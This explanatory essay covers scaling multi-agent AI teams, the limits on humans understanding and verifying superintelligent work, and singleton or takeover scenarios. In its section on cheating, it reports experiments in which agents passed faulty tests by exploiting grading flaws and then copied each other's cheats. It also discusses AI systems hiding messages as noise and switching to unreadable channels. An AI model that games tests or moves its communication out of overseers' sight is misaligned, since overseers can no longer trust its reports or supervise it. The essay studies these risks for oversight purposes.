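*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on web development and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. But total token use kept rising as teams grew, and tokens per agent is a poor guide to the best team size because it doesn't measure the quality of the software.

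The peak at four or eight agents is probably due to how these teams worked, since other designs keep improving with many more agents. Zhan and colleagues at Microsoft Research built Agensh, which has no orchestrator. Each agent looks at the goal and recent progress, claims a piece of work on a shared board, does it, tests it and merges it into a common code base. Most notes on the board are limited to 100 characters. The agents had six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch. They could run the original but not see its code.

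The average share of hidden tests passed on the benchmark's five hardest programs rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with 8, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. For one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024.

In Agensh, new notes still go to every agent, so each has more to read as the team grows. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system that strictly limits this reading. Its agents publish short messages to a shared store and cite the earlier messages they relied on. A search returns only a fixed number of messages, however many the store holds, and ranks them by relevance and by how often other agents have cited them. The ranking works a little like Hayek's tin price, because it condenses many local judgements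 into one number without anyone having to explain them.

In one test, agents using a small model had to find 20 contradictions that researchers had planted in software manuals. A single agent found 4.1% of them, 16 agents found 29.4%, and 128 agents found 50.9%. Two rival designs, in which agents took in everything their teammates shared, never found more than 7%. Neither had an orchestrator, so removing the centre wasn't enough by itself. Limiting how much each agent had to read seems to have mattered more.

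The table shows how many percentage points a team gained each time it doubled in size. For example, going from 1 agent to 128 takes seven doublings.

| Test | Team size | Score | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agensh, five programs | 1 to 8 | 19.3% to 20.7% | 0.5 |
| Agensh, five programs | 8 to 32 | 20.7% to 26.5% | 2.9 |
| Agensh, five programs | 32 to 128 | 26.5% to 28.8% | 1.1 |
| Agensh, pandoc | 1 to 128 | 33.9% to 50.9% | 2.4 |
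| Agensh, pandoc | 128 to 1,024 | 50.9% to 55.1% | 1.4 |
| ScaleMAS, contradictions | 1 to 16 | 4.1% to 29.4% | 6.3 |
| ScaleMAS, contradictions | 16 to 128 | 29.4% to 50.9% | 7.2 |
| ScaleMAS, theorem proving | 1 to 16 | 24% to 56% | 8.0 |
| ScaleMAS, theorem proving | 16 to 128 | 56% to just under 60% | about 1 |

Even if every doubling of the team adds the same gain, each extra agent adds less than the one before. On pandoc, the first 127 extra agents added 0.13 points each, and the next 896 added less than 0.005 each. If the latest gain per doubling continued, a score of 60% would take about 12,000 agents. Larger teams also used far more computation, because Zhan and colleagues fixed the time limit but not the budget. The 1,024 agents had about 800 times as much total working time as the single agent and scored 1.6 times as high.

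Zhan and colleagues showed that a team can grow without an orchestrator, but they didn't compare Agensh with an orchestrated team of the same size, so their results don't show whether a team does better without one. Qi and colleagues compared ScaleMAS with an orchestrated system of the same size, using up to 16 agents, and ScaleMAS scored higher for the same amount of computation. It also coped better with failures. When every agent missed one step in five at random, the orchestrated system lost more than half its score, because its orchestrator was sometimes missing. Eight ScaleMAS agents that missed four steps in five still proved 22% of the theorems.

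Qi and colleagues also checked whether the gains came from extra attempts, which is Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's concern. Four separate agents scored 38.0% on a web research task. They scored 46.8% when each had a private store for its own messages, and 55.1% when they could read one another's messages. About half of the improvement therefore came from communication, and the rest from storing their own messages.

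Some hierarchy re-emerged in Agensh without anyone planning it. With 128 agents, workers began to choose reviewers by experience, and with 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code. Both systems also remained partly centralised, with a single code base or message store and a goal that people had set.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents, roughly ten times as many as the largest Agensh team, and lasted 88 hours. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

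That is roughly 270 messages per agent, or one every 20 minutes, with 48,000 tokens of output per message, about as much text as a short book. These figures are rough because the totals may include other groups and many agents joined late. The group was much more like a large collection of separate thinkers that occasionally shared results than one tightly connected mind.

No single agent could have followed all this work. The team produced about 410,000 tokens a second on average, enough to fill a 272,000-token context in two-thirds of a second. The messages alone came at 8.5 a second. Linking every agent to every other would have required 50 million links, about 18 for every message sent.

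OpenAI got round this by dividing the agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. At first, agents worked on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier ones, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pick out the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

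The centre made only a few large decisions: which problems to attack, how to divide up the possibilities, when to move resources, and which ideas to spread. Sandberg suggested a similar arrangement for a very large mind, with a top level that decides only rarely. Keeping the groups apart for a while probably also preserved some variety, since agents that read everything from the start might all have followed the same early lead.

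OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that. Nobody ran a smaller team on the same problem, so we can't tell how much the last 9,000 agents added.

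Mathematics also suits this kind of organisation unusually well because only one line of work has to succeed, whereas a team running a supply chain would need most of its parts to work at once.

### How cheating spreads

Sharing information can also make a team worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, but they could report that it was faulty.

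When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Even without an example, adding one sentence that told agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised cheating among those working alone from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

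An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw these cheats in the record still cheated. They could see from the "rejected" label that the method was wrong, but could still learn from the code how to pass the test. A centre would probably do better to remove rejected work from the record than to label it.

Cheating also spread without central approval. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

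Warnings worked fairly well. When honest agents in these networks posted that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12% instead of reaching 30%. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But when the record had already marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

It isn't clear how often agents would copy cheats in ordinary use, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task had a faulty test. The habit didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so better training may solve much of the problem. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude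 model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

Soviet factories also met targets in ways their planners didn't want, but each manager had to find a trick or hear about it. In a team of near-identical agents with a shared record, a trick can reach every agent within a round or two, and most of them may react to it in the same way. Systems like ScaleMAS might be especially exposed, because a trick that many agents build on would rise in the search results. Qi and colleagues tested agents that failed outright, which is a much easier problem than agents whose bad work looks good.

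### The coordinator, the collective or neither?

A coordinator that tries to read and decide everything runs into a limit, because the amount it has to read grows with the number of agents. If it relies on summaries instead, it soon has almost no information about each agent. A model with a longer context could handle more agents, but each agent would probably also produce more for it to read. A coordinator still makes sense for a handful of agents on a task that divides well.

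The evidence for a limit on the team as a whole is weaker. Work that must be done in sequence gains little from extra agents, whether or not they have a centre. On work that divides well, the better designs kept improving or levelled off as agents were added, and neither Agensh nor ScaleMAS reached a size at which more agents clearly made the results worse. Each added agent does help less, so cost may stop a team from growing long before confusion does. The spread of cheating is a more serious threat to large teams, because extra computation doesn't fix it.

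None of this limits who can own the agents. OpenAI owned all 10,000, chose their problem and reassigned them when its priorities changed, even though no person or agent could have followed everything they did. The difficulty of coordination favours leaving detailed decisions to the agents, but it doesn't force the centre to give up its resources or its choice of goals. The centre can delegate for as long as the agents do what it wants, though Vaid's results suggest that it may not always notice when they stop.

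## How much of a superintelligence's work could humans understand or check?

The owners of a large team of AI agents must follow its work or test the results to tell whether it is still doing what they want. That is already difficult with today's teams. A superintelligence's work might be much harder to follow, and some theorists think that people would soon be unable to follow it at all.

### Why a faster society might look like noise

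Hutter imagined a society of software minds that keeps turning a fixed amount of matter into better computers while ordinary humans watch from outside. At first the outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. If the software minds ran a thousand times faster than a human, replaying the first nine hours at human speed would take a year. Eventually there would be too much to record, and the outsiders could measure only coarse quantities such as temperature. The society might then look to them like a black hole watched from a safe distance, an interesting physical process with no apparent connection to intelligence.

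Hutter's second argument is that the insiders would have good reasons to store information in as few bits as possible, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Anyone who found a pattern in a message could use it to shorten the message, so a message that can't be shortened has no patterns left.

In a small example from Shannon, a source emits A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. If the sender writes the letters as 00, 01, 10 and 11, about 69% of the bits are zeros, so an eavesdropper can tell that the stream isn't random. A better code uses 0, 10, 110 and 111. It averages 1.75 bits per letter, which is the source's entropy. Every bit is now equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, so the stream looks exactly like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the codebook.

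Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, considered the possibility that nobody has detected aliens because advanced civilisations compress their signals so well that we mistake them for noise. Bennett applied the same idea to AI. A system that copes well with new situations has probably found a very compact description of the world, so its reasons for a decision might be as unreadable as a compressed signal.

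Bennett also raised a problem unrelated to compression. People work out what someone means by assuming that person has needs and experiences like their own, then asking what that person could be trying to do. This may fail with a mind that has different drives, and people might not notice that it was signalling. Bennett concluded that to guarantee understanding and control, developers might have to give an AI human-like drives and experiences, and perhaps deliberately impair its thinking.

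### Eavesdropping and explanation

The compression argument is strongest against eavesdroppers, but even there it has gaps. No program can find the shortest description of every message, so real compression often leaves some pattern behind. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan (2016), in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox*, describe statistical tests that can reveal such patterns in compressed strings. A small error can also garble a tightly compressed message. In the better code above, ABAC becomes 0100110, and if noise flips the first bit, the receiver reads CAC. Practical links therefore add bits for correcting errors, and those bits follow rules that an eavesdropper might detect.

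A system wouldn't need to be more intelligent than humans to hide its messages, since ordinary encryption already makes a phone call look like noise.

A sender who wants people to understand can give them the four-entry codebook or go back to the longer code. Reading the compressed stream takes no intelligence once you have the codebook. Hutter accepts that the insiders might slow down and feed the outsiders information at the highest rate they could digest. Bennett says the more intelligent party is responsible for using terms the other can follow. The argument therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would be unable to explain itself. A compact idea can also be easy to understand. Newton's law of gravity summarises an enormous number of observations in one line, and children learn it at school.

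But learning a new codebook can take a long time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) treats each word as an index to a codebook entry that speaker and listener already share. Mathematicians build such entries on top of one another. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, the length of a definition written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, while its length stays roughly constant when it uses the names of earlier definitions. If every definition used two from the layer below, a line at the thirtieth layer would stand for about a billion basic terms. Nobody could read that many terms, but a student who had learned the layers in order could read the line. If a superintelligence's ideas rested on thousands of new layers, a person might need more than a lifetime to learn them all, even if the superintelligence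 could explain each one clearly.

The best evidence that people can learn from a machine that outperforms them comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They searched its network for patterns of activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns and studied AlphaZero's answers, and all four then did better on new puzzles.

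The evidence is weak because the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researchers also discarded any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the program's knowledge is beyond people. It does show that experts can learn some of it, even though the program wasn't trained to explain its moves.

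AI systems don't have to communicate with one another in human language, however. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human could follow, after discovering that both were AIs. They argue that models shouldn't use language as their internal representation either, and accept that this would make them harder to audit. How easily humans can follow an AI's thinking will therefore depend partly on how much its developers favour speed over readability.

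### How fast people take things in

Even a perfect explainer would have to work at a speed humans can follow. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) summarises how the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured that speed for speech. They compared recordings of 15 short texts in 17 languages, with ten native speakers reading in each. Languages with faster speech, such as Spanish, carried less information per syllable, and all 17 conveyed roughly 39 bits per second.

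Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reached a lower figure of about 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general. They counted only differences that affect the result of a task, so how hard a typist hits the keys doesn't count. An expert typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, giving about 10 bits per second. In another example, a champion looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second.

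| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |

The table's two figures for speech differ so much mainly because they measure it at different levels. Coupé and colleagues measured how predictable each syllable was from the one before. A listener who follows the whole sentence can predict much more, so they learn less from each syllable. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on comparing animal communication with speech, likewise cites about 39 bits per second for sounds but only about 13 for words.

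According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which may account for most of the information a person handles. But Sauerbrei told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Reviewing an AI's plan is a conscious task, so the objection gives little reason to think a human supervisor could do it at a higher rate.

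Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can convey a lot when both people share a language, a history and a situation. A supervisor who knows a factory well may learn more from "the third kiln again" than a stranger would from a ten-page report. The rate in bits per second therefore limits how fast new distinctions reach someone, but it puts no simple cap on how much that person understands.

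Brain implants probably wouldn't much raise the rate at which people communicate. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk would communicate through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring real gains, but thinks that beyond some point the limit is how fast a person can form the next thought or choice. Whether the brain produces thoughts much faster than people can express them is still an empirical question.

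### Reading 130 billion tokens

OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. At a common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, that is 97.5 billion words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At that rate, one person would need about 780 years to read it all without stopping, or about 3,400 years at 2,000 hours a year. Both figures are underestimates, because people read mathematics more slowly than ordinary prose.

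About 78,000 people reading non-stop could have kept pace with the agents during the 88 hours, but somebody would then have faced the orchestrator's problem of combining their impressions. One supervisor could have read a 100-word summary from each of the 10,000 agents in 70 hours, but the summaries would have been only about 1/100,000 as long as the original text.

*Leverage Laws* (2026) makes a similar point about everyday work with agents. It splits each exchange into two flows. How fast people speak or type limits the flow to the agent, and how fast they read or listen limits the flow back. The time for an exchange is the sum of the two:

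time = (bits to the agent / human output rate) + (bits to the person / human input rate).

For example, an 18,000-word report takes 76 minutes to read, and dictating a 2,000-word reply at 160 words per minute takes another 12 or 13. A faster model wouldn't shorten either time, but a better one might if it could work out which 1,000 words the person most needed. The person would then depend on the model's judgement about what to leave out.

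### Checking can be much easier than finding

Nobody had to read the 130 billion tokens to check the proof. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 10,403 takes some searching, but checking that 101 and 103 work takes one multiplication.

Proof assistants such as Lean make this possible for mathematics. Whoever writes a proof states each step in a formal language, and a checking program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, explains that this suits AI well because it doesn't matter if a model makes things up. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

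Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) gives an example of work that people can check without reading all of it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write a version that a computer can check. This version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At five seconds a line, a person would need about nine working years to read it. To trust the result, they only need to understand the one-line statement and have good reason to trust the checker.

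OpenAI reports that the search for the Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it took 17. For the formalising and checking, the company used GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof. A system can help people check a superintelligence's work without being as capable as the superintelligence.

### Questioning a stronger mind

Complexity theorists study interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two socks that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the socks behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the socks differ in colour, the friend can always tell. If they are the same, the friend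 can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the socks differ, even though they can't see the difference.

The same idea works for enormous calculations. Suppose an AI states how many of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of 40 projects satisfy a few hundred rules. Counting them directly would mean trying about a trillion combinations. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a much quicker way to check such a count:

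1. The verifier turns the rules into a formula that equals 1 for every acceptable combination and 0 for every other. The formula also accepts numbers besides 0 (leave a project out) and 1 (include it).
2. The prover sends a short formula for how the total depends on the first project alone. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total.
3. The verifier replaces the first project with a random number and asks the same question about the second, and so on through all 40.
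4. At the end, the verifier has to work out the original formula only once, with the 40 random numbers filled in.

A prover that lies about the total has to send a false formula in the first round. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few values, so the random number almost certainly forces the prover to lie again in the next round. In the last step, the verifier does its own calculation and catches the lie. If the random numbers are drawn from about 2⁶¹ possible values, the chance of a lie going undetected through all 40 rounds is less than one in a hundred trillion.

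Soon afterwards, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. That includes working out who wins in many board games. In principle, a machine that plays badly could use the method to check that a position is a win without being able to play the winning moves.

The method lets the verifier check the answer with little computation, but the prover still has to do the full calculation. With 400 projects instead of 40, even a superintelligence might not be able to count the combinations. The verifier also has to choose random numbers that the prover can't predict, which may be difficult if the prover controls the verifier's computer.

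Without such a conversation, some claims are hard to check even when the AI is right. If an AI finds a 900-kilometre delivery route, it can show the route and anyone can add up the distances. But to prove that no route is shorter, it needs an argument that covers every other route, which may be extremely long. People can therefore confirm that a plan is better than their own much more easily than that it is the best.

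### What a successful check leaves open

A proof shows that a precise statement is true, but somebody still has to decide whether it is the right statement. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved C and D, which allow an outside force on the fluid. Checking the proof can't settle whether mathematicians cared more about a fluid without such a force, so they had to read the statement and judge that themselves.

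The gap matters more for software. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). This kind of work used to take experts years, and Claude also found long-undetected bugs along the way. The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

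According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than a hundred million digits, so ordinary testing could not cover them all. But the guarantee holds only for those entry points and for a model of one type of chip and operating system. It also doesn't mean that the libraries produce correct output, so an image library that turned every photograph into a grey square could pass.

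People can write better specifications, and AI can help them. But a full description of what a hospital's software should do might be nearly as long as the software itself. Supervisors may therefore need help to understand the specification too, and if they can't understand it, they are no better off than if they couldn't read the code.

Proofs also can't establish facts about the world. A computer can check that a bridge will stand if its steel has a certain strength, but somebody has to test the steel. Some predictions are easy to check, such as the time of the next eclipse, but others take too long. If an AI says that a medicine is safe to take for 30 years, a proper test takes 30 years. A government that wants to act sooner has to rely on indirect evidence and the AI's track record.

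A proof also cannot settle what people should want. Even if an AI proved that one tax system would raise incomes and another would reduce inequality, voters would still have to choose between them.

### When output grows faster than attention

Theoretical computer science is now a test case for what happens when AI produces research faster than people can take it in. Its leading conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. The STOC list shows 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have about 50 papers to read if three members read each paper.

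Besides the volume of submissions, the organisers worry that AI tools let people make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows AI in both writing and reviewing, but it therefore requires every author to be human and limits each to five submissions. Authors must also submit a 20 to 30 minute video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to give the talk in person, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Reviewers aren't required to watch the videos, because watching all 1,665 would take at least 555 hours.

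These rules test whether a human understands the work, which a proof checker can't do. They also treat understanding as valuable in addition to a correct result. The organisers call them experiments, and nobody yet knows whether they will work. A person can learn to present a proof well without being able to tell whether a step is wrong.

Programmers have already had to spend time checking AI work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI tools. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. That time explains at most part of the delay, and today's models are far better than the ones in the trial. In the same year, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* that teams with high AI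 use merged 98% more code changes, while the time to review a change rose by 91%. Other differences between the teams may explain part of this, but the pattern is what one would expect if people had become the bottleneck.

As AI gets better at writing code, human review limits a project's speed more, as Amdahl's law describes. If writing took 70% of a project's time and reviewing took 30%, instant writing would make the project at most 3.3 times as fast while people still reviewed everything at the old pace. Companies can then review less, have other AI systems review the code, or ask for proofs that it is correct. Kleppmann prefers proofs, and would take AI code that came with one over code a person wrote by hand.

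### Whose limit is it?

The machines in these examples didn't have to wait for people to understand them. Claude, for example, could write the next line of its Fermat proof whether or not anybody had read the last one. Unless people insist on approving an AI's actions, their slow understanding mainly limits what they can get from it and how well they can supervise it.

People can benefit from things they don't understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see whether patients felt pain and woke up afterwards. A superintelligence's inventions could be useful too wherever the results are quick and obvious. Supervision is hardest where results are slow or disputed, as with advice on how to run a central bank or what to teach children, because people who can't follow the reasoning can't reliably test the outcome either.

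Slow human communication does limit an AI when it needs to find out what people want. At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person could tell it at most 576,000 bits a day, or about 70 kilobytes. It could learn more by watching what people do, but people can't give a considered opinion on a plan they don't understand. A superintelligence would have to slow down to consult them only if it wanted to serve them well.

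## Would these limits stop one actor from taking and keeping control?

A superintelligence that didn't care about serving people could skip the slow work of consulting them. It might then waste a lot of resources, but that wouldn't necessarily make it weak. An actor can be good at one of gaining control, keeping it and using resources well, and bad at another. Most of the evidence about central planning concerns only how well a planner uses resources.

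### Ruling without running everything

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and has effective control over major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a superintelligence, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

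In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world completely. A company with such an advantage could become a singleton by stopping anyone else from catching up, but it could also choose not to.

A singleton doesn't have to run an economy. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent one that people would hardly notice because it only enforced a few background conditions. This would take far less information than planning an economy. A Soviet planner who tracked every product in every place would have had billions of quantities to decide. A ruler who only wanted to know whether any of the world's 500 largest data centres was training a rival AI would need one yes-or-no answer from each, or at most 500 bits, which a human could take in within a minute. But the answers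 might be lies, and the rival might be somewhere that isn't on the list.

Waste does matter while a contest is close. Suppose an actor holds a share s of the world's resources and wastes a fraction w of them, while everyone else wastes nothing. The actor still has more to use than all the others together if

s(1 − w) > 1 − s.

An actor with 60% of the resources can waste up to a third of them and still match all its rivals combined. With 90%, it can waste up to 89%. If the rivals with the other 10% grew by 5% a year and the actor by only 2%, they would need about 76 years to catch up, and the actor would have to leave them alone for all that time.

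When one state ruins its economy, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and foreign technology and ideas may filter in. Bostrom points out that none of this would help in a bad singleton. Soviet planners kept power for decades despite such outside pressure. The inefficiency of planning is therefore a good reason to expect a singleton to be wasteful, but not to expect it to collapse soon.

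### Slow experiments and missing permissions

Limits on information may do more to stop an actor from gaining control in the first place. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes an AI agent's effect on the world with the expression

IKC + KC + C.

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge, and C is control, the actions the agent can carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. If C is zero, the sum is zero, so a brilliant agent that can't act or communicate achieves nothing. The C on its own at the end represents an actor with enough authority to do great harm without much knowledge or intelligence.

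The expression is only a sketch, but Luuk also simulated agents that gain new abilities by testing hypotheses. An agent's chance of choosing a hypothesis that works is

β + (1 − β)r,

where β is the agent's intelligence, measured as the probability that it picks out the best hypothesis, and r is the chance of success if it picks at random.

If r is 5%, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 90.5% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 14.5% of the time. Suppose a new weapon requires 50 discoveries, one after another, and each test takes a week. The more intelligent agent needs about 55 weeks and the less intelligent one about 345. But a perfect agent would still need 50 weeks, so once an agent is very intelligent, further intelligence hardly helps. If each test is instead a calculation that takes a minute, the more intelligent agent finishes in under an hour. Luuk accepts that this kind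 of protection is much weaker in purely digital fields.

Waiting for permission also reduces the advantage of intelligence. If ten of those one-minute steps each need a signature that takes a day, both agents need a little over ten days. In Luuk's simulation of a digital field, the more intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as the other without such checkpoints and 2.8 times as fast with them. Luuk concludes that restricting what AI systems can do and know matters more than restricting how intelligent they are.

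The size of the advantage depends heavily on how Luuk set up the simulation. With these two values of β, the faster agent can be at most nine times as fast, because 0.9 divided by 0.1 is nine. Nobody knows what β a human expert has. The simulated agent also tests one hypothesis at a time, while a superintelligence with enough money could run a thousand experiments at once, or design one experiment that settled ten questions.

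An actor may also be able to take control without any new discoveries. In one route to catastrophe, which Luuk calls a "disaster waiting to happen", the dangerous system already exists and only a narrow authorisation stands in the way. The head of a government with a large army already has most of the C in the formula. Slow experiments would delay someone who had to invent new weapons much more than someone who could take over existing institutions.

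### Rivals close behind

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single AI would get far enough ahead to dominate. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought one AI might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, Hanson argued that progress mostly comes from many small improvements by many teams, which copy from and trade with one another. He argued that this would produce many competing AIs, with the leader only slightly ahead.

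How much a lead is worth depends on the speed of progress. If AI capability doubles every year on some scale, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as capable. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger if progress stays gradual.

Leads also shrink when knowledge leaks. Developers can copy some of an AI model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then used 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because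 developers can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced chips.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026, when three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The agencies wrote that this had gone on since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. According to CyberScoop, they also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

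China's foreign ministry replied that the country's AI came from its own "technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, the commerce ministry had also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In talks that same month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

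A US official told Reuters that the government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Either account gives Hanson some support, because both imply that a lead is hard to keep. If the American officials are right, a company can't easily sell access to a model without helping its rivals, and if the Chinese officials are right, rivals can catch up by their own efforts.

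But this is evidence about models that companies offer to the public. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose income, but rivals couldn't collect the model's answers. For instance, nobody can use OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which anyone can study, to rebuild the model that found it. Distillation also leaves the copier dependent on the leader. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

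An actor preparing to take over would have strong reason to stop selling access once its model became valuable enough. The leak through sold access is therefore most effective at limiting control during ordinary commercial competition, and may stop when it matters most. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends deliberately dispersing power by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

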